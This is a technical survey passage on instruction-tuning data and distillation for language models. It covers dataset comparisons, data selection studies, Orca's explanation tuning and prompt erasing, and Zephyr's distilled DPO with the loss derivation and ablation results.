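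Evol-Instruct did worse than ShareGPT in all three columns, which contradicts WizardLM's claim that evolved instructions are better than those from real users. The AlpacaEval gap is within the margin of error, and the two comparisons used different base models and versions of the data. Still, the advantage reported in 2023 doesn't seem robust.

Magpie's lead is only partly due to its instructions. Its teacher also belongs to the same model family as the student. When Xu and colleagues had Qwen2 7B answer the instructions in the smaller teacher's dataset instead, the student's AlpacaEval score fell from 22.7 to 15.0, barely above WildChat's.

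### Open datasets since 2025

Newer collections combine these methods. Tülu 3, SmolTalk and the Dolci Instruct data for Olmo 3 each have about a million examples or more.

| Dataset | Source of prompts | Teachers named | Examples | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Real users' requests, existing skill datasets, and new prompts written from the viewpoint of invented personas | GPT-4o for the new prompts | 0.94 million | Quality rules; removal of test questions |
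| SmolTalk | Magpie with added instructions, tasks on rewriting and summarizing, existing mathematics and coding data | Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 72B | 1.1 million | Smaller models that check quality and safety; removal of near-duplicates and test questions |
| Dolci Instruct | WildChat, tool use, precise instructions, coding, science | GPT-4.1, among others | 2.1 million | Filtering followed by tests of different mixtures |

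*SmolLM2* (2025) describes the largest component of SmolTalk, a set of three-turn conversations filtered from an initial million. In the developers' tests, this set beat Magpie's data on most benchmarks, and it beat OpenHermes 2.5 and UltraChat by a wide margin on MT-Bench and on a test of following precise instructions. Its teacher was much larger than Magpie's, so part of the gain may come from better answers.

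*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Dolci Instruct kept many old prompts but replaced the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with new ones from GPT-4.1. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 302,406 examples from WildChat in the dataset and 227,579 on tool use, a category that the 2023 assistants hardly covered.

*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on Tülu 3 and SmolTalk with identical settings. Across 14 tests, the average rose from 41.7 without fine-tuning to 50.3 with Tülu 3 and 51.4 with SmolTalk. The two datasets performed about equally well overall, even though 95 percent of Tülu 3 is single exchanges and 70 percent of SmolTalk is longer conversations. Tülu 3 did better in coding, scoring 58.5 percent to SmolTalk's 54.5 on one test.

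Rewriting is also still in use. In the *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026), strong teacher models add complex constraints to simple instructions, then rules and a scoring model filter the results. *FineInstructions* (2026) applies the idea to pretraining by turning web documents into instructions and answers that a model can train on from scratch. A judge model with 3.8 billion parameters rates each pair from 1 to 5, and only pairs rated 4 or higher are kept.

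### Quantity, difficulty, diversity and filtering

Datasets differ in many ways at once, so comparing them shows little about what makes one work. To isolate the causes, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, trained LLaMA 13B on 6,000 examples in each run and changed only how they chose them. They selected from two pools, one with 300,000 examples from ShareGPT, UltraChat and WizardLM, and one with 100,000 from Alpaca and other lower-quality sources.

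To measure complexity, they had ChatGPT make 2,000 Alpaca instructions harder in five steps and then rank all six versions side by side. A small model trained on these rankings could score the entire pool. They built a quality score in the same way, by having ChatGPT improve the answers. The resulting students had these MT-Bench scores:

| Rule for choosing 6,000 examples | Better pool | Weaker pool |
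|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest instructions | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Answers the base model finds least predictable | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| Longest answers | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Highest complexity score | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Highest quality score | 6.19 | 5.67 |

In a separate comparison, skipping examples that were too similar to ones already chosen raised the score from 5.82 to 6.17 in the better pool and from 4.34 to 4.68 in the weaker one. Complexity, quality and diversity each helped, and combining all three gave 6.46 in the better pool. In the weaker pool, though, choosing the longest answers worked about as well as using either learned score. Choosing unpredictable answers worked poorly because they were usually very short.

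Longer answers may also explain part of the apparent benefit of harder instructions. Xu and colleagues counted 473 tokens per turn in the Evol-Instruct data and 67 in the Alpaca data. Harder instructions draw longer answers, but the two datasets also used different teachers, which may account for some of the gap.

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four simple measures on two base models and two non-synthetic datasets. For each measure, they sorted the examples, cut them into thirds with equal numbers of tokens and trained on each third. The ratio of answer length to prompt length best predicted low loss on new examples. One plausible reason is that only answer tokens count in the loss, so a high ratio gives more training signal for the same amount of text. Scores from an LLM judge barely separated the thirds. They ran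 each experiment only once.

Other evidence on whether difficult examples make better training data is mixed. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) found that more difficult examples, when placed in a model's prompt, tended to help it less with related instructions. Djuhera and colleagues found almost no correlation between difficulty labels and the quality of prompts or answers. For long reasoning traces, *s1* (2025) found that selecting for difficulty alone worked less well than selecting for difficulty, quality and diversity together.

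Studies seem to disagree about whether more examples help, but the way they selected examples can explain much of the difference. Liu and colleagues matched the result of all 300,000 examples with only 3,000 selected ones, and adding more selected examples eventually lowered the score. They took the best examples first, so each addition was worse than the last. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on random subsets of a million synthetic instructions, where a larger subset has the same average quality as a smaller one. The model's AlpacaEval 2.0 results improved steadily as the subsets grew.

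Even at constant quality, more data can bring only small gains. Ten times as much unfiltered data from Magpie's smaller teacher raised the AlpacaEval score only from 22.0 to 23.0. In the same series of tests, a model trained on GenQA's 6.47 million synthetic conversations scored 9.1, lower than one trained on ShareGPT's 112,000. More data can also hurt. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that training on all 1.1 million SmolTalk examples gave less coherent answers than training on a version with 460,000.

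Lack of variety is one possible cause. *Beyond Quantity* (2026) tested data for coding agents, which use software tools to complete tasks. Scores fell as the number of examples grew with several competing datasets, which the paper attributes to noisy and repetitive data. The score kept rising up to 5,000 examples with the paper's own, more varied data.

However, variety is hard to measure. *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (2025) measured the average distance between the embeddings of the instructions in each dataset. WildChat scored 0.93 and Magpie 0.92, so this measure cannot explain the large gap between the students trained on them.

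Filtering by quality also introduces distortions. Xu and colleagues' main filter removed poor instructions, near-duplicates and badly rated answers, then kept the 300,000 examples with the longest answers. Compared with the same amount of unfiltered data, it raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate from 22.2 to 29.5 percent, but the length-controlled rate only from 21.7 to 25.1, so correcting for length removes more than half of the apparent gain. None of the six filters they tried was best on every test.

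A quality filter can also remove whole kinds of task. Djuhera and colleagues drew 100,000 examples each from Tülu 3 and SmolTalk. They had Llama 3.3 70B rate the prompts, scored the answers as well, and kept about 80,000 of the best-rated examples. Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher in grade-school mathematics when trained on this selection than when trained on the Tülu 3 sample (66.6 versus 65.9 percent), but much lower in coding. They then changed the procedure to preserve a range of tasks as well as quality. Applied to the full datasets, the new procedure produced TuluTalk, which had 14 percent fewer examples than Tülu 3. Models trained on TuluTalk matched or outperformed those trained on either source dataset on key benchmarks.

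## Explanation tuning and prescribed reasoning strategies in the Orca models

Alpaca's teacher had to answer in under 100 words, so the answers used to train the student rarely included the reasoning behind them. For the Orca models, which Microsoft introduced in 2023, the researchers prompted the teacher to explain how it reached each answer and trained the student on these explanations. They aimed to address a weakness that Gudibande and colleagues had found in imitation models, which copied ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy.

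### How explanation tuning works

A system message is a general instruction that a developer puts before the user's request and that the assistant should follow whatever the user asks. *Orca 2* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2023) describes how the first Orca model was trained with such messages. The researchers wrote a set of them by hand, such as instructions to think step by step or give detailed answers, and combined them with a large and varied set of user prompts for the teacher. The student then learned from the teacher's answers by ordinary SFT, with the system message included in its prompt. This method also produces more data, because a strong teacher answers the same question differently under different messages, so ten messages and 50 kinds of question give 500 combinations.

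Orca's prompts came from FLAN, a collection that turns academic datasets into instructions. ChatGPT supplied 5 million answers and GPT-4 another 1 million, so Orca had about 85 times as many examples as Vicuna had conversations. The student was LLaMA 13B.

Both Orca models trained in stages. Orca 2 started from the newer LLaMA 2 and trained for one pass on FLAN's own short answers and three passes on the 5 million answers from ChatGPT, the weaker teacher. It then trained for four passes on the million GPT-4 answers and 817,000 new examples. Training the 13-billion-parameter version took 80 hours on 32 A100 processors, roughly 13 times the computing time of Vicuna 13B. The ChatGPT answers presumably prepare the student for GPT-4's, but the published Orca 2 scores all come from staged training, so the effect of the order can't be determined from them.

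### Removing the strategy from the prompt

Orca 2 stopped applying general-purpose messages to every kind of task, arguing that the best way to solve a problem depends on both the task and the model. GPT-4 may answer a hard question correctly straight away, while a 13-billion-parameter model needs to write out the steps. The researchers sorted 1,448 FLAN tasks by hand into 23 categories and 126 subcategories, then chose a strategy for each subcategory, guided by how well the first Orca had done. The strategies included working step by step, recalling relevant facts before answering, extracting passages from a text, and answering directly.

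One of their examples asks for the correct order of five sentences. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. Bruce was frightened until he learned that she was unhurt.
2. He often saw terrible accidents, and they upset him.
3. One day he had to go to the scene of a crash.
4. Bruce was a police officer who dealt with traffic accidents.
5. He recognized his friend Tanya's car at once.

The correct order is 42351. GPT-4 answered 43152 with no special instruction and 43521 when told to think step by step. When told to answer and then explain, it gave 43152 again, then explained why the order should be 42351. Only a detailed instruction written for this kind of task produced the correct final answer.

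The researchers kept that answer for training but removed the detailed instruction, a step they call prompt erasing:

| | GPT-4, when writing the answer | Orca 2, in training |
|---|---|---|
| System message | Identify the theme, look for causes and effects, find the opening sentence, arrange the rest, then give the order as numbers | A generic message describing Orca as a cautious, helpful assistant that follows instructions carefully |
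| Task | Put the five sentences in order | The same |
| Answer | The worked steps, ending in 42351 | The same text, as the target |

The earlier method would also have shown the student the detailed instruction, so the student could have learned to use the strategy only when asked. Here the student has to produce the steps from the task alone.

The missing instruction is hidden information of the kind that Leo Gao described, so the student can at best match the average over the strategies that the teacher might have received. If the developers had randomly assigned a step-by-step strategy to half the tasks and a direct one to the other half, the student would learn to choose between them at random. But every task in a subcategory has the same instruction, so the student can infer the strategy from the kind of question, which it could not do with a founding date it had never read.

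It is harder to establish whether the student learns to choose a reasoning strategy. The cleanest test would compare Orca 2 with a student trained on the same answers but with the detailed instructions left in. Mitra and colleagues made 5,000 extra examples of the sentence-ordering task, trained Orca 2 on them without the detailed instruction, and tested it on new stories, but they compared it only with GPT-4 under various instructions and with other assistants.

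Some indirect evidence suggests that Orca 2 does not choose its strategy robustly. The researchers tested it both with no system message and with the generic cautious one from its training. A student that chose its strategy from the task alone should behave much the same in both cases. For the 13-billion-parameter model, however, the cautious message raised accuracy from 58.0 to 70.9 percent on DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, and from 59.1 to 65.7 percent on grade-school mathematics. It also raised the score on one set of logic puzzles from 10.8 to 50.8 percent, but these puzzles have only two possible answers, so guessing would score about as well.

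In summarization, however, the same message did harm, raising the share of summaries that GPT-4 judged to contain unsupported material from 11 to 29 percent. On inspection, the researchers found that Orca 2 sometimes reasoned beyond the source text and put its conclusions into the summary, where they were often true but not supported by the text. The message seems to work partly by triggering careful reasoning, even on tasks that don't need it.

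### Scores against Vicuna and ChatGPT

The main results come from two sets of hard questions. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) covers 23 kinds of reasoning task, and AGIEval uses questions from exams such as the SAT and the LSAT, the American law school admission test. According to *A Survey on Symbolic Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024), the first Orca beat Vicuna 13B by more than 100 percent on BBH and by 42 percent on AGIEval.

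The table gives some of the BBH scores. Vicuna's scores come from earlier results compiled by Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023) in *The CoT Collection*, and the others come from Mitra and colleagues. All are percentages of questions answered correctly, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| BBH task | Guessing | Vicuna 13B | Orca 1 13B | Orca 2 13B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
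| Deducing the order of seven objects | 14 | 1.2 | 39.2 | 42.0 | 35.2 | 52.0 |
| Tracking seven objects as people swap them | 14 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 25.2 | 32.4 | 50.4 |
| Tracking three objects | 33 | 23.2 | 35.2 | 46.8 | 45.2 | 64.4 |
| Working out when something could have happened | 25 | 16.0 | 63.6 | 46.8 | 64.0 | 95.6 |
| Average of all 23 tasks | | 23.3 | 47.8 | 50.2 | 55.4 | 69.0 |

The first Orca more than doubled Vicuna's average and came within eight points of ChatGPT, one of its teachers. But ChatGPT scored only 48.9 in the compilation by Kim and colleagues, which would make Orca and ChatGPT almost equal.

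Picking options at random would get about one in seven questions right on the first task, but Vicuna got about one in 80, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable choice rather than choosing badly. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on ShareGPT conversations, much as Vicuna's developers had, and tested it on BBH with three worked examples in each prompt. It scored 40.4 percent, compared with 39.3 percent for the untuned LLaMA under the same conditions. Part of Orca's lead over Vicuna therefore probably comes from its ability to answer in the required form without worked examples.

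The same caution applies to Orca 2. On average across six reasoning tests, the 13-billion-parameter version scored 28 percent higher in relative terms than WizardLM 13B and 48 percent higher than Meta's assistant, LLaMA-2-Chat 13B. All three have the same base model. On BBH, Orca 2 leads WizardLM by 11.7 points, but WizardLM scored between 0 and 1.6 percent on three tasks with only two possible answers. Without those three tasks, the lead is 7.6 points, which is still a substantial gain from training.

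Orca 2 looks less impressive when compared with its base model. Wang and colleagues measured 48.9 percent on BBH for untuned LLaMA 2 13B with three worked examples in the prompt, while Orca 2 reached 50.2 percent with none. The tests differ in their details, but the result fits the view that fine-tuning mostly makes existing abilities easier to use. A small assistant that reasons without worked examples is still useful, since users rarely supply them.

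The scores also provide little evidence that Orca 2's tailored strategies work better than the first Orca's general ones. The average rose by only 2.4 points, and the base model also changed. Wang and colleagues, using their own training mixture, gained 7.3 points on BBH just by replacing LLaMA 13B with LLaMA 2 13B.

The ranking was different on MT-Bench, which tests conversation. GPT-4 gave Orca 2 13B an average of 6.15 out of 10, below WizardLM 13B at 6.36, LLaMA-2-Chat 13B at 6.64 and ChatGPT at 8.01. Mitra and colleagues attribute Orca 2's weak follow-up answers to the lack of conversations in its training data. Orca 2 did better on tests with fixed answers than with a judge that rewards style, which is roughly the reverse of the imitation models' results.

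Distillation can therefore transfer more than style, but a student can also copy the style of an explanation without reasoning correctly. In the task of tracking seven objects, where the answer depends on getting every step right, the first Orca did no better than guessing after training on 6 million explained answers. In one published Orca 2 example, five people swap colored balls. Claire and Dave swap first, so Dave now holds Claire's white ball, yet two steps later the model's answer has Dave passing on a yellow one. The final answer is correct only because the question is about Alice, whose ball those mistakes don't affect, so a test that marks only the final answer would give full credit.

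*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) reports a more extreme form of this in students trained on much longer reasoning. These students mechanically reproduced the teacher's patterns, repeated themselves and second-guessed their own work, sometimes without reaching an answer.

### What the explanations contribute

Orca's training data differed from Vicuna's in three ways at once: it had explained answers, far more examples, and prompts that resemble academic tests. Other experiments have varied these factors separately, or nearly so.

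The work by Kim and colleagues is the closest match to Orca's use of explanations. They started with Flan-T5, a model already trained on FLAN tasks with mostly short answers, and trained it further on 1.84 million explanations that OpenAI's Codex wrote for 1,060 of the same tasks. With 3 billion parameters, the model's BBH score rose from 34.1 to 38.4 percent when it reasoned before answering, but fell from 37.1 to 36.2 percent when it answered directly. With 11 billion parameters, its score rose from 38.6 to 42.2 percent with reasoning and from 41.0 to 42.6 percent without it.

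The model had already trained on these tasks, so benchmark-like prompts can't explain these gains, though the extra training might. Kim and colleagues also ran a comparison that avoids this problem, training the underlying base model on the explanations alone, with about an eighth as many examples as Flan-T5 was trained on. The average of its two scores was slightly higher than Flan-T5's at 3 billion parameters (36.7 versus 35.6) and about the same at 11 billion (39.5 versus 39.8). One explained answer thus seems to be worth several short ones in training, but the gain is a few points, far less than a doubling.

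A cleaner and more recent test points to larger effects. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, answer the same 1.3 million prompts with and without reasoning. They then trained separate students on each set of answers. Three judge models compared only the final answers with the correct ones.

| Student's parameters | Open-ended general tasks: answer only / with reasoning | Open-ended mathematics: answer only / with reasoning | General multiple choice: answer only / with reasoning |
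|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 24.9 / 41.3 | 17.7 / 22.4 | 49.6 / 43.5 |
| 3 billion | 52.2 / 64.7 | 39.9 / 55.4 | 72.0 / 75.6 |
| 7 billion | 56.4 / 70.4 | 45.0 / 66.3 | 79.1 / 84.2 |
| 14 billion | 66.1 / 74.2 | 53.6 / 74.7 | 82.3 / 90.4 |

Each pair uses the same teacher, prompts and number of examples, so the gains come from the reasoning text. But that text was 5 to 20 times as long as an ordinary answer and much longer than the explanations in the Orca examples, so Orca's explanations may produce smaller gains. Reasoning data lowered the smallest student's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. When the prompts were all mathematics problems, that student also did worse on open-ended general tasks, scoring 8.2 percent after training on reasoning data, compared with 31.8 percent after answer-only training.

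Longer responses also cost more money. For the same amount of computation, a developer could train a larger student on plain answers, and Boizard and colleagues found that this was usually the better choice. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on answers alone matched a 3-billion-parameter one trained on reasoning, with a fifth of the training computation. For students with 7 billion parameters or more, reasoning data was worth the extra computation on open-ended tasks. Training first on plain answers and then on reasoning for the last quarter of the examples brought most of the improvement. This lends some support to Orca's practice of starting with simpler answers, though in this study the same teacher wrote both sets.

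It is not entirely clear why explanations help. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three small students on three sets of commonsense multiple-choice questions. In one question, the student has to say whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster, and the teacher's explanation is that bodybuilders are usually stronger. The researchers put the explanation before or after the answer, and in some runs shuffled its words. The table averages their results over the nine combinations of student and dataset.

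| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9% |
| Explanation, then answer | 69.9% |
| Answer, then explanation | 73.2% |
| Shuffled explanation, then answer | 32.7% |
| Answer, then shuffled explanation | 72.0% |

The student did best when the explanation came after the answer, even though it then answered before writing any reasoning. Most of the benefit remained when the explanation's words were shuffled, and Wadhwa and colleagues found that a few key words were enough. The explanation must have helped during training by showing the student which ideas connect the question to the answer, such as strength in the baseball example.

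These students were small, with at most about 2 billion parameters, and the questions required little more than a single inference. The order of the steps should matter much more in arithmetic or object tracking, where later steps need the results of earlier ones. Still, a gain from explanations does not prove that the student has learned to reason as its teacher does.

### What the test-like prompts contribute

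Training on FLAN with its original short answers, without a teacher, is a way to measure the effect of the prompts. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B this way on 100,000 FLAN examples, whose answers averaged 31 tokens. Its MMLU score rose from 42.3 to 50.6 percent, slightly higher than with ShareGPT conversations, but it won only 3.2 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval. Its BBH score rose only from 39.3 to 40.8 percent, but the prompts in that test included worked examples, which would hide any benefit from learning the format.

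*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) also found that FLAN data helped on question-answering tests but did poorly on users' requests. The Orca models are strong on exams and relatively weak in conversation, which is therefore roughly what one would expect from their prompts alone.

Mitra and colleagues disclose that Orca 2's training data included the training portions of seven of the benchmarks used to evaluate it, including three of the six reasoning tests. One of the three is GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems on which the first Orca scored 26.5 percent and Orca 2 scored 59.1 percent. They count BBH and AGIEval as new to the model, but one of AGIEval's nine sections is AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems whose training portion was also in the data. Orca 2 outscores the first Orca on AGIEval by 4.2 points with that section and 2.8 points without it.

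*The Flan Collection* (2023) treated BBH as a test of tasks outside its training data, so BBH is probably the fairest of the published comparisons, although answer format is a problem.

### What the amount of data contributes

No experiment enlarges Orca's dataset and changes nothing else. Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues (2024) came closest in *AgentInstruct*, which introduced Orca 3. They trained one copy of Mistral 7B on 3.8 million examples, mostly from the earlier Orca datasets and other public collections, and another on those plus 22 million new ones. The extra data raised the BBH score from 48.6 to 61.8 percent, AGIEval from 42.7 to 56.8 and MMLU from 60.3 to 70.0. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, hardly changed (27.7 to 28.1 percent).

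The new examples also came from a different process, in which teams of GPT-4 agents turned web articles, textbook chapters and code into exercises, made them harder and wrote the answers. The agents did not start from benchmark questions, which removes the most direct form of overlap with the benchmarks. But the researchers had them write LSAT-style questions, such as which fact would most strengthen an argument. The score on AGIEval's LSAT logical reasoning section rose from 43.5 to 63.1 percent. The experiment shows that a much larger and more varied dataset can help a great deal, but it does not separate the effects of size, variety and practice with exam formats.

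Other results suggest that dataset size matters least of these factors. *A Survey of Large Language Models* reports that adding more instructions lowered LLaMA 7B's BBH score from 29.8 to 26.6 percent. Kim and colleagues found that 10,000 explanations from 1,060 tasks improved BBH scores more than 180,000 explanations from nine tasks did.

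## Distilling preferences with the Zephyr method

Alpaca, Vicuna and Orca learned by copying text written by a teacher. A teacher can also judge answers that other models wrote, and the student can learn which of two answers the teacher prefers. Tunstall and colleagues used both methods to train Zephyr-7B, released in October 2023. They needed no human annotators, and a typical training run took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

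### The three steps

The first step was ordinary SFT of the base model Mistral 7B, with one pass through the 200,000 cleaned UltraChat conversations.

The second step used UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, four models from a pool that included Claude, Llama and Falcon wrote an answer. GPT-4 then scored every answer on criteria such as following instructions, honesty and helpfulness. Tunstall and colleagues averaged each answer's scores and labeled the best one "chosen". They picked the "rejected" answer at random from the other three, rather than always using the worst, because they wanted the comparisons to be more varied and harder.

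GPT-4 is the teacher in this step, but the student receives only its judgment of which answer in each pair is better, which is at most one bit of information per pair.

In the third step, Tunstall and colleagues trained the student on these pairs in three passes, using direct preference optimization (DPO). They call this distilled DPO, or dDPO, because a model supplies the preferences that people would normally provide.

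### Where the DPO loss comes from

DPO pursues the same goal as OpenAI's preference training, but without a separate model to score answers and without generating any new text during training. The goal is to find a model $\pi$ whose answers earn a high score, or reward, $r$ but which stays close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which for Zephyr is the student as it stood after SFT:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

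This problem has a known solution. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results with a factor $Z(x)$, so that they add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

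Tunstall and colleagues left out the logarithm in front of the fraction in this equation. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) give the full equation. The omission looks like a typing error, since Zephyr's training objective contains the logarithms and could not be derived from the equation without them.

The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about how judges choose. It sets the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ at $\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The factor $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. That is convenient, because computing it would mean adding up every possible answer. The result is the DPO loss:

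$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student in training, $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. Each fraction compares the student with the reference model, a frozen copy of the student from before DPO, so its logarithm measures how much more or less likely the student has become to write that answer. The factor $\beta$ converts these changes into reward. With a small $\beta$, the student has to move far from the reference model before the loss on a pair becomes small. Zephyr used $\beta = 0.1$.

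### One update, worked through

Suppose that partway through training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The student has become about 7.4 times as likely to write the chosen answer as it was after SFT, and about a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. The margin between the two rewards is

$$0.1\times 2-0.1\times(-3)=0.5$$

The modeled probability that the teacher prefers the chosen answer is $\sigma(0.5)=0.62$, and the loss is $-\ln\sigma(0.5)=0.47$. Before the first update, both log-ratios are zero, so the probability is 0.50 and the loss is 0.69.

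The update raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's. Pan and colleagues give the gradient, with $\hat r$ standing for $\beta$ times the log-ratio:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The weight $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$ shrinks as the student gets the ranking right. In the example it is $\sigma(-0.5)=0.38$, down from 0.50 at the start. At a margin of 5 it would be below 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the student still ranks wrongly or ranks correctly by only a small margin.

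The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also give a margin of 0.5, even though they mean the student has become less likely to write either answer. DPO can therefore lower its loss while making even the preferred answer less likely, whereas SFT's loss on an answer rises when that answer becomes less likely.

### How good Zephyr was

| Model | Parameters | Source of preferences | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
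|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7 billion | GPT-4's rankings, with DPO | 7.34 | 90.6 | 61.4 |
| Xwin-LM | 7 billion | AI rankings, with reinforcement learning | 6.19 | 87.8 | 50.0 |
| Vicuna | 33 billion | None; copied answers only | 7.12 | 89.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama2-Chat | 70 billion | People | 6.86 | 92.7 | 69.8 |
| WizardLM | 70 billion | None; copied answers only | 7.71 | not tested | 65.0 |
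| GPT-3.5-turbo | not public | People | 7.94 | 89.4 | not tested |

In 2023, Zephyr beat Llama2-Chat-70B on MT-Bench, 7.34 to 6.86, with a tenth of the parameters. Some of that performance came from the base model, since Mistral's own 7-billion-parameter assistant had already scored 6.84. GPT-4 judged the benchmark, and it had also ranked Zephyr's training answers but not Llama2-Chat's. On MMLU, which is scored without a judge, Llama2-Chat-70B was more than eight points ahead.

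Zephyr came close to proprietary assistants in several MT-Bench categories but was far behind them in mathematics and coding. One published example, which Tunstall and colleagues picked to show DPO favorably, asks for a startup's total software spending over two years if it spends $8,000 in the first year and half as much in the second. After SFT alone, the student answered $16,000. After DPO, it correctly answered $12,000. Asked about a third year at half the second year's spending, it correctly worked out $2,000 for that year, but added $8,000, $4,000 and $2,000 to get $12,000 instead of $14,000.

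### Ranked pairs compared with copied answers

To find out which steps mattered, Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways, using one pass for each stage.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback, no SFT | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1 |

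DPO cannot replace SFT. The student that skipped SFT never properly learned the conversation template. It correctly answered a riddle about overtaking the second runner in a race, then kept printing the markers that separate the speakers.

The last two rows are the most informative, because both students saw the same chosen answers after the same first stage. Further SFT on those answers lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.45 points, while using DPO to train the student to prefer them to worse answers raised it by 0.36. The extra SFT lowered the scores on both tests, although Tunstall and colleagues describe it as having no impact. DPO's AlpacaEval gain over plain SFT was 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 on each score, which doesn't support their description of DPO as a large improvement on both tests. The fully trained Zephyr, with three passes of DPO, reached 90.6 on AlpacaEval.

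Copying hurt, possibly because UltraFeedback's best answers come from many models with different habits, so the student had to imitate an inconsistent mixture. Comparing answers may reduce this problem, since habits that the two models share appear in both answers. But the ablation has no control with random or reversed labels, so it does not prove that the teacher's preferences caused the gain.

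After one pass of DPO, the student ranked nearly every training pair correctly, which is normally a sign of overfitting. Surprisingly, two more passes still improved its conversation scores. But if the first stage had included more than one pass of SFT, longer DPO training made the student worse.

The student's behavior can keep changing after it ranks a known pair correctly, because a correct ranking only requires a positive margin. The finding has not held up as general advice, though. *Olmo 3* describes AlpacaEval scores that rose until training used about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, then stopped improving or fell, while scores on competition mathematics were still rising. Its developers made a single pass and tuned the number of pairs like any other setting. Zephyr's three passes cover about 190,000 comparisons but only 64,000 different prompts.

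### Learning from the gap between two answers

If copying the better answers hurts and comparing them with worse ones helps, the useful information may lie in the difference. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a student can improve by learning to prefer a weak answer to an even weaker one, even when both are worse than what the student already writes.

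In one experiment, researchers removed from UltraFeedback every answer written by a model roughly as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better, then trained the stronger Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.9 over eight tests. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average to 56.1, while DPO on the preference pairs raised it to 64.5.

A toy experiment shows the mechanism more clearly. Llama 3.2 3B normally puts 5.9 bold section headings in an answer. Geng and colleagues trained it on answers with two or three:

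| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO on pairs with 3 headings each | 6.1 |

SFT made the student's outputs more like the examples. DPO moved them in the direction in which the chosen responses differed from the rejected ones, far beyond anything in the data, until the student was turning nearly every word into a heading. The last two rows give the controls that Zephyr's ablation lacked.

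Pan and colleagues derived a formula that accounts for the overshoot. If the chosen answers come from one distribution, $\pi_w$, and the rejected ones independently from another, $\pi_l$, the student that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The better writer gives A 60 percent of the time and the worse writer 40 percent. The ratio is 1.5 for A and 0.67 for B, which favors A by a factor of 2.25. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula raises this factor to the tenth power, about 3,300. A student that started with no preference would end up giving A almost every time, even though the better writer gives it only 60 percent of the time. Training normally stops long before this point, but it still moves the student toward A.

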